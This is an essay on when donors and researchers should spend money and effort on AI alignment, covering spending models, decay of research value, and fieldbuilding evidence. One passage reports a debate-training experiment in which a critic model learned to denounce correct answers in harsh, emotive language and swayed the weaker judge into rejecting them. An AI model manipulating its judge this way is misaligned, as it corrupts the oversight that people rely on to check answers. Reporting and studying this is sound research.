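# When to spend money and effort on AI alignment before transformative AI arrives

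## What is being scheduled and what it is meant to achieve

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Philanthropic donors fund part of this research because they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. They fear that such AI, if badly aligned, could cause disaster, even human extinction. Their money is limited and the danger is in the future, so they and the researchers they fund must decide how much of the work to do now and how much to leave until just before transformative AI arrives.

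The philosopher Toby Ord set out this question of timing in 2014, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. A recent survey of 174 experts had found a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so Ord could think in decades. Some forecasters now expect a much shorter wait, and donors who believe them have only months to decide when to spend. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI.

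### The decision in its simplest form

Imagine one donor with a fixed sum of money and one group of researchers. Transformative AI will arrive on an unknown date, and the donor wants the best possible chance that things go well on that date. Each year she decides how much to spend and keeps the rest invested.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a formal model close to this picture, with a single funder who controls all the money earmarked for AI risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI of roughly human breadth and ability.) The model's user chooses what "going well" means, such as AI causing no existential catastrophe or AI sharing human values. For every possible arrival date, they multiply the chance that AI arrives then by the chance that it goes well given the preparation completed by then, and add up the results.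 The best schedule is the one with the largest sum.

An invented example shows how the better schedule can depend on a donor's beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose the donor thinks it is equally likely to come in three years or in twelve. A hasty schedule gives a 50% chance of success at the early date and 55% at the late one, while a patient schedule gives 30% and 70%. Averaged over the two dates, the hasty schedule has a 52.5% chance of success and the patient one 50%. If the donor instead puts the chance of early arrival at one in four, and the success rates for each date stay the same, the patient schedule is better, with a 60% chance against about 54%.

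Most charity, such as buying mosquito nets, does some good every year, whereas preparation for transformative AI yields its benefit on one date, and money unspent by then has contributed nothing to it. This simple picture omits that a donor might care about having money afterwards, as Cook and Corlouer acknowledge. She might also fund policy work that delays AI's arrival. They assume in their model that she can't affect the date, and they expect this omission to matter little if AI comes soon and more if it comes late.

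How much society should spend in total is a separate question. The economist Charles Jones modelled it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025) and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he considered.

### Money keeps and labour does not

Money left unspent this year can be spent next year, usually with some interest. Ord assumed a real return of a few per cent, enough to buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. Cook and Corlouer used a long-run rate of 8.5%, based on past returns on American shares, which would double the money in about eight years. Interest is therefore a good reason to wait if transformative AI is decades away but a weak one if it is close, because two years at 8.5% add less than a fifth. A donor who saves for such a short time needs another reason, such as expecting to know better what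 to buy.

Savings can also disappear. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer added up the wealth of the effective altruism movement, the community behind much of this philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the total. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month.

A researcher who sits idle this year still has only one year's work to give next year. Instead of direct work, meaning work on the safety problem itself, she can train so that her later work is more valuable, or recruit and teach other people who will work later. She can also take a well-paid job and save the earnings to hire someone else in future, though the savings will be less useful if the right people are not for hire when the time comes.

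A donor can choose how much money to spend each year, but working hours pass whatever anyone decides, so the choice about labour is how to use them. Ord's essay is mostly about labour, and he recommends an order for different kinds of work. Cook and Corlouer's main model is mostly about money, and they recommend a spending rate, the share of a funder's capital to spend in a year.

Funders turn money into labour by hiring, but Cook and Corlouer remarked in 2022 that funders seemed to lack both the capacity to vet projects and projects that could absorb large sums at high returns. A donor who saves money to spend just before transformative AI arrives is betting that these shortages will ease. They might ease if AI labour (research done by AI systems and bought as computing time) becomes good enough to replace scarce people, because saved money could then buy labour when it is needed.

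### Spending and the research it builds

Spending is a flow, which donors count in dollars per year. Protection when transformative AI arrives comes from a stock, which is everything past spending has built that is still useful. Cook and Corlouer include technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers and safe AI models in the stock of research. They treat influence as a separate stock, defined as the degree of control that safety-minded people have over how others develop AI, through personal connections or policy.

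A donor can add to the stock of research and influence only gradually, at a rate limited by her spending, while some of what she has already built up wears away. Research gets lost, or becomes less relevant when AI developers change their methods. Influence over a company fades if a rival overtakes it. In Cook and Corlouer's main estimates, influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, while research loses about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to lose half.

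The 3% annual loss given for research is low by their own reasoning. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of the work on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until 2050. A loss of 3% a year would leave about 43% after those 28 years, well above the top of their range. If only 1% remained useful, research would lose about 15% of its value a year and halve in little more than four years. Faster decay weakens the case for starting research now if AGI is distant. It matters much less if AGI is two years away, since about 72% of the value would remain even at the faster rate.

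Preparation is a stock built up by the flow of spending over all the years, including those when spending was low. A field that spends ten times as much a year as it did five years ago is therefore not ten times as well prepared.

### When AI arrives and how fast it then improves

The decision depends on two uncertainties about time, which people easily confuse. "Timelines" refers to a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. "Takeoff" is the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, and a fast takeoff is a short one.

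Someone can hold short timelines and still expect a slow takeoff. She might think that AI will match human researchers in 2028 but need another fifteen years to far surpass them, because experiments, factories and institutions slow it down. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but a transformed world much later. She imagines AI that in 2028 can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make each calendar year. An answer of two or three implies a slow takeoff, and a hundred implies a very fast one.

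The speed of takeoff determines how much the donor can achieve by spending late, when near-transformative systems already exist but safety work can still affect the outcome. In a slow takeoff, this window may last years, giving researchers time to study systems close to the dangerous ones, so money spent then can buy useful results. In a fast takeoff, the window may close before she has signed contracts to fund the work.

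Professional forecasters estimate the two quantities separately. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also made the November forecast, first estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The update then estimates the time from there to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, a period that starts earlier than takeoff in the usual sense. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, made some adjustments to the group's model that shorten takeoff and others that lengthen it. He capped some of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years and left others uncapped, and in a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks that the model might miss. His colleague Eli Lifland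 shortened his takeoff estimate, mainly because AI may also automate the design and production of computer hardware.

Beliefs about the date can change quickly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, still gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029; three months later he and all his co-authors thought 2027 likely. Other observers' views vary more widely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical. A donor has to choose a schedule that does tolerably well across that range.

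### Two forms of diminishing returns

Doubling the money seldom doubles the research, because the best projects get funded early, good people are scarce, and larger teams spend more of their time on coordination. Writers on timing express this in two mathematical forms, which lead to different schedules.

Cook and Corlouer use a power law in which the research a funder adds in a year is proportional to x^η, where x is that year's rate of spending on research and η (eta) is a number below 1. They set η at 0.3, so doubling the spending multiplies the output by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, and a fifth of the budget would produce about 60% of the results. This value is a guess by Cook, who supplied the estimates and wrote that he had thought about each parameter for at least five minutes, and sometimes only five. His 90% interval for η runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling the spending could add between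 7% and 52% to the output.

Under this form, the same money produces less research when it is spent faster. Ignoring interest, $100 million spread over ten years at η = 0.3 produces five times as much research as it would in a single year. Waiting to earn interest makes up little of the difference. Ten years at 8.5% would turn the $100 million into about $234 million, but spending that larger sum in one year would yield only 29% more research than spending $100 million in one year. The advantage of spreading depends heavily on the guess for η. It falls from five times to two and a half at η = 0.6, and rises to about eight at 0.1.

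*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) instead uses the logarithm of total work. Let x now stand for all the relevant work that anyone does on the problem before the solution is due. The chance of success rises roughly in line with log x, so doubling x from 100 researcher-years to 200 helps as much as doubling it from 200 to 400. The marginal value of work is therefore proportional to 1/x, so one more researcher-year is worth four times as much when the total is 100 as when it is 400.

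The reason for using a logarithm is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. If its difficulty is uncertain even to within a factor of a hundred, it is about as likely to take between 100 and 200 researcher-years as between 200 and 400, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to whole fields. Suppose a field has about the same number of problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. Solving the problems at the next order of magnitude then takes ten times as much work as solving those at the last, for about the same benefit.

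Some evidence supports the pattern. Cotton-Barratt noted that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them have grown exponentially, although he accepted that other causes may be at work. He also expected the rule to fail at both ends of a field's life, with better returns near the beginning and worse ones near the end. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in young ones. If a square root also fits alignment research, which is a young field, quadrupling the total work would halve the value of the next unit. Under a logarithm, it would cut that value to a quarter.

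The power law concerns the pace of spending, so it counts against saving everything for a final year, even for a donor who is alone in the field. The logarithm does not depend on pace, but it makes the value of a donor's contribution depend on how much everyone else will have done by the arrival date, because a researcher-year is worth far more on a neglected problem than on a crowded one.

### The pulls towards early and late work

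Waiting gives money time to grow, and people who work closer to the arrival of transformative AI can understand the problem better. Ord calls the disadvantage of working long before then "nearsightedness". But transformative AI may arrive before a patient donor has spent much, some research takes years however many people work on it, and recruits need time to become useful.

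## Why later work can be better aimed

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord illustrates nearsightedness with someone who thinks AI is the largest danger to humanity and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers were going to do her work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more than research. Ord blames her for relying on luck when she could have waited until she had a better idea of what mattered most, but not for failing to foresee what she later learned.

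### The argument and its number

Ord argues that the further off a danger is, the less anyone can tell about what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to act on it. People who know less are more likely to choose work that turns out not to help. They cannot get that labour back, and they would have chosen better if they had waited. Ord concludes that, other things being equal, a unit of labour to reduce existential risk is worth more the later it is done.

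Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime and the period just before transformative AI is long enough for them to use it. The conclusion also applies mainly to direct work. Donors can put money or political influence toward whatever problem turns out to matter, so Ord thinks nearsightedness reduces the value of these resources much less.

The relevance factor, n, is the value of a unit of work done now as a fraction of the value of the same work done close to transformative AI. If n is 0.5, two researcher-years now achieve as much as one researcher-year later. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research later, an n below 0.1. He did not calculate this figure, and he had in mind a wait of 25 to 35 years.

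Even when n is very low, some money should go to early work, because the first dollars spent in any period achieve the most. Suppose a donor divides her budget between two equally long periods, one now and one close to transformative AI, and output in each period follows the power law with η = 0.3. Ignoring interest, she achieves the most if her early spending is n^(1/(1−η)) times her late spending. The early period should then get about 4% of the budget if n is 0.1, and about 27% if n is 0.5.

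### Four ways for early work to lose value

Early work can address the wrong risk. In 2014, a donor who wanted to prevent human extinction had to choose between AI, engineered diseases, nuclear war and other dangers, and might have chosen badly. Donors who have settled on AI can make the same mistake on a smaller scale, for instance by funding years of research on accidents when deliberate misuse turns out to be the larger danger.

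Work on the right risk can still take the wrong approach, even when the danger is only a few years away. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018, recalls in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a real or simulated body. One team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would become intelligent by hunting and eating each other. As Ngo remembers it, even DeepMind's work on language in 2018 and 2019 took place inside game-like environments. A safety researcher who designed methods for simulated hunters in 2018 would have been preparing for the wrong kind of AI about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

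Other early work is well aimed but adds little, because someone else would have done it before transformative AI arrived. If a safety researcher publishes a method in 2018 that AI companies would have found themselves in 2021, and transformative AI arrives in 2027, the world has the method by then either way. The researcher's work adds only what people gain from having it three years sooner.

Work can also take less effort if it waits for better tools. If better software and models let one person do in a month what once took a team a year, the team could have spent that year on something else and still had the result when it mattered. AI labour would be an extreme case.

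Modest losses of each kind are enough to produce Ord's figure. Suppose an early project has a 70% chance of addressing the right risk, a 40% chance of taking a useful approach if it does, and a 60% chance of doing something nobody else would have done. Suppose later tools would also halve the money and effort it needs. These numbers are invented and none is extreme, but multiplying them (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5) gives 0.084. Late work sometimes falls short of its ideal value too. If it kept 60% of that value, n would be 0.084 divided by 0.6, or 0.14.

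### Work that was useful once

Alignment work can be wasted because it is misaimed and never helps with the problem that ends up mattering, or because it helps with a real system but becomes obsolete when developers change their methods. A donor can reduce the first kind of waste by choosing projects more carefully, but even a perfectly chosen project can become obsolete. Research that becomes obsolete may still have made the AI of its own day safer.

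Cook and Corlouer estimated how quickly research becomes obsolete by guessing how much of the 2022 research on language models would still be useful in 2050. They converted this guess to a yearly rate by dividing by 38 years, but the two dates are only 28 years apart. As a result, their range gives losses of about 3% to 12% a year, when it should give about 4% to 15%. The error may explain why they settled on a rate as low as 3%. Their 90% interval runs from 1% to 20% a year, so research might lose half its value in three and a half years or in nearly seventy.

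Ord's estimate covers every kind of loss, but it can be put on the same scale. If research loses 90% of its value at a steady rate over 25 to 35 years, it loses between 6% and 9% a year. At those rates, research done two years before transformative AI would keep more than 80% of its value. Someone who agreed with Ord in 2014 could therefore favour direct work now after changing her mind only about when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's own figure also depends on that date. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, research done in 2014 will have had only 13 years to lose value, and at the same rates it would keep 30% to 43%.

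A steady rate is a simplification. Research loses much of its value in jumps, when the field moves to a new kind of system, as it did from DeepMind's virtual worlds to ChatGPT. A project that begins a year before such a change may lose nearly all its value in that year.

### What became of research from before 2020

Researchers can test the argument against the alignment work of the 2010s, because they can now see which parts of that work proved useful for the systems of 2025 and 2026.

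The most widely used method was learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. According to Ngo, researchers began with agents that learned simple behaviours in toy environments and then moved to language models. This led to OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose techniques were used in ChatGPT. DeepMind used the method for a chatbot called Sparrow, which was important for its later Gemini models, and Anthropic did similar work that led to Claude.

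It is less clear that the early start mattered. Christiano, who helped develop feedback training, has argued that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that it became increasingly certain that someone else would have developed feedback training anyway. He was responding to the accusation that his work had sped up dangerous AI. But if others would soon have done the same work, the safety benefits of doing it early were also small.

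In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture disputed Christiano's reasoning because few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and an idea that seemed obvious to him might not have seemed obvious to them. Ngo also doubts Christiano's account. He points out that OpenAI's human raters preferred a small model trained with feedback to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. If Ngo is right, the early work had a large effect, but part of that effect was to make ChatGPT possible, which drew many billions of dollars into AI development. Anyone who thinks this made the world more dangerous might give this research a negative n.

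Christiano and some of his colleagues meant feedback training as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than its human judges. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed going further with debate, in which two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a human judges, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that true answers would be easier to defend than false ones. Ngo thinks that, to a first approximation, work never got beyond the first step. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute was still working out which gaps remained and what research could close them.

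Researchers began training language models in this way on a small scale. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes experiments from 2026 in which one AI proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, and ended higher than without a critic but lower than when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. However, the critic learned to denounce correct solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers warn against reading much into them.

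Debate fits Ord's point about later tools. The 2018 idea has lasted, but that year's language models could not have carried on such a debate. A researcher who spent the years since refining the rules on paper might have missed the problem with the critic, which appeared once the models began to train. In this case, it was worth coming up with the idea early, which took few resources, and leaving the more resource-intensive work until later.

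Agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making, has the weakest link to present systems. Its main home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the comments under Ngo's earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one of the field's early contributors wrote that it has little connection to the AIs companies are developing now, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Ngo disagreed because he hopes a theory of agents will help people align neural networks. He compared the field today to physics before Newton, when nobody could have imagined that such simple laws would explain so much.

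Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has had more practical use. Anthropic tried several interpretability methods when it assessed the alignment of its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. One was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily. Researchers adapted it to language models only in the 2020s, so the aim of looking inside networks has lasted better than the early techniques.

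Even newer techniques have quickly become dated. Robert Wiblin, summarising an interview with the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, called sparse autoencoders the field's biggest bet and said they had not met initial expectations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team explained that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which it could measure progress. Others think the shift is premature. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler and more accurate descriptions of the circuits inside networks.

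Feedback training is therefore the only one of these four lines of work that became a standard part of building the main commercial systems, and the one that companies had the most reason to develop on their own. This is roughly what we would expect from Ord's argument, although four cases are too few to determine n.

In a 2023 reply to Conjecture's post, Christiano said he thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work closer to catastrophe, but that the average gap was smaller. A donor who funds many projects should care about the average. Suppose nine projects in ten have an n of 0.05, while the tenth has an n of 2 because later researchers build on it. The average n is then about 0.25, about five times that of the typical project. Christiano's figure for the typical project is close to Ord's, but both are informal guesses, so their agreement is weak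 evidence.

### How far the argument still holds

The record above is incomplete and could mislead in either direction. It covers lines of research that people still discuss, and adding the forgotten failures would probably lower the average n. But it also leaves out benefits that never appear in a product, such as learning that a promising method fails.

Ten years may also be too short to judge a theory. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. This is a reason to fund some theoretical work, but it does not help a donor choose which work, because a future breakthrough and a dead end can look the same after ten years.

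A more serious difficulty for Ord is that early direct work helps to show which problems matter. He accepted that some specialist research might have to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. He justified this research by its effects on later work, so it did not change his overall picture. That reply is reasonable for a small amount of exploratory research, but the argument for waiting assumes that people will know more later, which depends on someone doing the work that produces that knowledge.

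AI companies produced some of the information that helps target later safety work, and they did so for their own reasons. Safety donors did not have to pay anyone to discover that advanced AI would be built on language models, but they could not count on the companies to find out which safety methods fail. If every safety researcher had waited, those who started in the late window would know what the dangerous systems looked like, but they would still have to make the early mistakes.

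The largest change since 2014 is that researchers now have capable systems to study. In its first paper, which Ngo quotes, Anthropic argued that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for working on indirect or speculative questions, because no general and highly capable AI was available, but that large language models had removed that excuse. Researchers can now test a method on the direct predecessors of the systems they worry about. Transformative AI is also much closer on many forecasts. For both reasons, n for direct work should be well above Ord's 0.1, unless the field changes course again. Some experts at DeepMind once expected AGI to develop in a simulated world, and today's expectation that it will develop from language models could also be wrong.

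Better knowledge of the problem does not remove the other losses. In the invented example above, raising the chance of targeting the right risk to 90% and the chance of a useful approach to 70% increases the product from 0.084 to 0.19. But if AI tools will soon cut the cost of the same research by 80% instead of half, the product falls to 0.076, slightly below its original value. A donor who expects AI to become a good researcher therefore has reason to be selective about what she funds now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) recommends starting on ambitious ideas and methods that the next generation of AI is less likely to make obsolete.

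## Early work that enlarges or redirects later work

A researcher who expects her direct work to be badly aimed can still be useful early on by persuading the field to work on something else, improving her own skills, or bringing in people and money for later. Ord calls these course setting, self-improvement and growth, and he thinks each is worth more the earlier it happens.

### What the three terms mean

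Course setting means changing what a field works on. Ord gives the hypothetical example of effective altruists training many specialists in a single risk when they should be building more general skills. The longer they take to notice, the more effort they waste, so it helps to look for the better course early. As a possible example, Benjamin Todd thinks 80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation he co-founded, was too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT changed the situation.

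Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that takes little upkeep. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than near its end, because the graduate has more years to use it. Organisations can also improve, by becoming more efficient or less likely to collapse. The gain still has to make up for the time it took. If a year of study raises a researcher's output by a quarter, that takes four more working years.

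Growth means using labour or money now to have more later. Investing money is the simplest case, but Ord put more weight on recruiting, because recruits can recruit others. He guessed that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord's example in *Broad Timelines* is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

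Few movements keep growing at the same rate, because the people easiest to persuade join first. While a movement is growing by 20% a year, starting a year sooner makes it 20% larger on every later date, so the benefit keeps increasing. Ord contrasts this with an organisation that raises $10,000 a year, improves until it raises $1 million a year, and then stays at that level. Reaching that level a year sooner replaces one $10,000 year with a $1 million year, a gain of $990,000 however long the organisation continues. Ord therefore treats growth that soon levels off as a kind of self-improvement.

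Ord counts money, political influence, earning potential and supporters of the cause among the resources that suffer little from nearsightedness. But some recruits can adapt more easily than others. Much of what someone learned in 2018 about training agents in virtual worlds would have been of little use once the field turned to language models, while skill in designing experiments or running a team would have carried over easily.

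Ord thought that growth or course setting in 2014 might plausibly produce "ten times as much value", while specific research might produce less than a tenth. He did not calculate either figure. If he was comparing both with later direct work, then by his estimates an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of direct work that year.

### Training one newcomer

The longer a recruit can work before transformative AI arrives, the more he contributes. Suppose a researcher spends a year training one newcomer, who becomes productive two years after the training starts. If transformative AI comes in one year, the newcomer contributes nothing. If it comes in four years, he contributes two researcher-years, and if it comes in ten, he contributes eight. If the researcher had spent the year on direct work instead, it would have produced one researcher-year in every case.

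The table shows these gains in researcher-years, with averages for two forecasts. The probabilities of arrival in one, four and ten years are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the slower forecast, and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the faster one. In the last row, the newcomer spends his first productive year training someone else, who also needs two years to become productive.

| Use of the year | AI in 1 year | AI in 4 years | AI in 10 years | Average, slower forecast | Average, faster forecast |
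|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Train one newcomer | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Train a newcomer who trains another | 0 | 1 | 13 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

On the slower forecast, training a newcomer is worth more than three times as much as direct work, and it would still be slightly better if he were only a third as productive as his trainer. On the faster forecast, training is worth only a fifth more than direct work. It becomes the worse choice if the newcomer is less than 83% as productive as his trainer, or if the chance that he leaves before contributing anything is more than one in six.

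The results also vary widely around these averages. On the faster forecast, training has a 70% chance of producing nothing, and two-thirds of its expected gain comes from the 10% chance that AI takes ten years. Having the newcomer train someone else raises the average gain to 1.5, but 87% of that comes from the ten-year case, and the gain halves if AI takes four years.

A junior researcher may also stop being useful before transformative AI arrives, if AI learns to do his job first. Someone who begins two years of training in December 2026 will finish at the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably exist by then. The junior researcher might still be useful for directing and checking AI labour, but training for that should cover different skills.

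Course setting loses less of its value if transformative AI arrives soon, because people who already have the skills can often change direction within weeks or months. Persuading a tenth of a field of 1,000 people to switch to work twice as valuable would add as much as hiring 100 more people, without the need to train them. Persuading a tenth of a field of 30 would add the equivalent of three people.

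### How fast the field has grown

Counts of people working on AI safety are rough and usually cover more than alignment research. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), he put the numbers at about 600 and 500. He found 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, a few of which had closed.

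These totals imply growth of 40% a year, but the curve McAleese fitted to his 2025 data has technical staff growing by only 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. Part of the difference comes from how he counted. His later list includes organisations missing from the earlier one, which makes recent growth look faster than it was. He also assumed that every organisation had always had its present number of staff, which makes growth since 2010 look too slow. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from the year it was founded.

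One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years is about 35% a year. Another commenter noticed that McAleese kept finding people who had been in the field for years, and calculated that the true present total might be 50% to 100% higher. Todd is confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, though not tens of thousands.

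80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) credits much of this growth to deliberate recruiting and training, but acknowledges that advanced language models also drew people in. McAleese's counts rose slowly until about 2020 and then quickly, which fits both explanations. The rest of AI grew at least as fast. OpenAI expanded from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the number of machine learning papers published has been roughly doubling every two years. Safety researchers may therefore now be a smaller share of the people working on AI, even though there are many more of them.

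The research organisation Forethought says in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 21% to 56% larger after two years and 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten. Forethought thinks similar growth could plausibly continue for another ten or twenty years, although the movement could also fade or lose its resources.

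Neither record shows how much an extra hour of recruiting achieves. A field can grow by 30% a year because its subject is in the news, and another recruiter might then add very little. We would need to know how many of her recruits would have joined without her to estimate her effect.

### What training programmes achieve

The largest body of evidence comes from MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, initially for 12 weeks. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the programme has trained 446 fellows in four years with more than 100 mentors. About 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded organisations, including the testing company Apollo Research.

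Richards reported a similar result from an earlier survey of alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, though well over a third of those were doing so independently rather than in a job. Only 46% of the alumni surveyed replied, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. If half of those who did not reply were still working on alignment, the share among everyone surveyed would be about 63%.

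*Where do AI safety fellows go?* follows 647 alumni of nine programmes, including MATS, and also finds that about 80% still work in AI safety. The author warns that this result is preliminary and relies partly on AI tools and partly on personal judgement. The data cover only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, so some of those counted as staying in the field were still in training.

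If 80% of newcomers stay, the 1.2 researcher-years expected on the faster forecast fall to 0.96, slightly less than a year of direct work. But a good programme probably takes its mentors much less than a year for each newcomer. If it takes a quarter of a year, training beats direct work on the faster forecast when at least 26% of the newcomers who stay would not otherwise have entered the field. On the slower forecast, 10% is enough.

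Nobody has measured that percentage well. 80,000 Hours cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which more than 60% of several hundred respondents named a particular fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path. Some of them would presumably have entered the field anyway, though they may be right about what influenced them.

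BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work in the field full-time. 80,000 Hours guesses that the courses made each of those workers 10% more likely to join, which would make BlueDot's seven staff responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If the true effect is 1%, they are responsible for about ten.

The BlueDot figure is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's count. Nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety jobs would make up most of the 1,100 people he found in 2025. Almost everyone in the field probably didn't take the same course, so BlueDot probably defines an AI safety job more broadly, or McAleese missed a large part of the field.

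### How growth can go wrong

Ord warned in 2014 that a movement could grow too quickly. New members might know less, bring different values or make the movement more likely to collapse. 80,000 Hours adds that a clumsy introduction can put off the most capable people, who have good alternatives. It considers such failures much rarer than successes, but it recruits people itself, and it admits that people who never join are hard to survey.

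A shortage of experienced staff makes dilution more likely. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, nearly twice as many people as McAleese found in the whole field a year earlier. 80,000 Hours reports that the field has many early-career people but few experienced managers. It describes one policy fellowship that received thousands of applications for a single round but only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run it. When supervisors are this scarce, a person who can supervise applicants adds much more than another applicant does.

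Recruits may also use their training to make AI more capable. In Richards's summary, one of the 72 MATS alumni who replied (1.4%) worked on capabilities. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists two more who replied too late for the statistics. Two of these three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them combining it with alignment, and the third worked with start-ups meant to improve safety. Counting all three gives about 4%. To cancel out the good done by the 78% working on alignment, each would have to do about twenty times as much harm as a typical alignment researcher does good. Someone who thinks early safety research itself sped up dangerous AI, as Conjecture's critics of feedback training do, would reject this comparison, because if that research is harmful, recruiting more people to do it makes things worse.

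Putting growth first also has a practical limit. In a 2014 comment on Ord's essay, an anonymous reader argued that a movement needs interesting research to attract people who want to do research, because talk about research attracts people who like to talk about it. Ord had already accepted part of this argument. He thought that some early research might be necessary to give the subject academic credibility, and that a movement would struggle to survive if its work stayed abstract for long. Direct work and growth therefore overlap. For example, a professor who publishes good papers may also train dozens of students.

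### Whether growth should still come first

Ord proposed that career advice should shift over a period of 25 to 35 years from movement building and course setting, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Over 25 years, growth at Forethought's rates would make a community 11 to 265 times as large, so it would hardly matter if the first few years produced no research. At the same rates, a donor who expects transformative AI in two years can hope for growth of at most about 50%, and many of the new people would still be learning when it arrived.

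Ord now expects a shorter wait for transformative AI, with a median date of 2038, although he thinks it could plausibly come in three years or in a hundred. He still believes that people working on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Recruiting loses more, because a recruit contributes a little each year and an early arrival cuts off the remaining years. However, because the field is growing, each early researcher does a larger share of the total work if AI comes soon. Cotton-Barratt argues from explicit models that such early scenarios may be getting too little investment.

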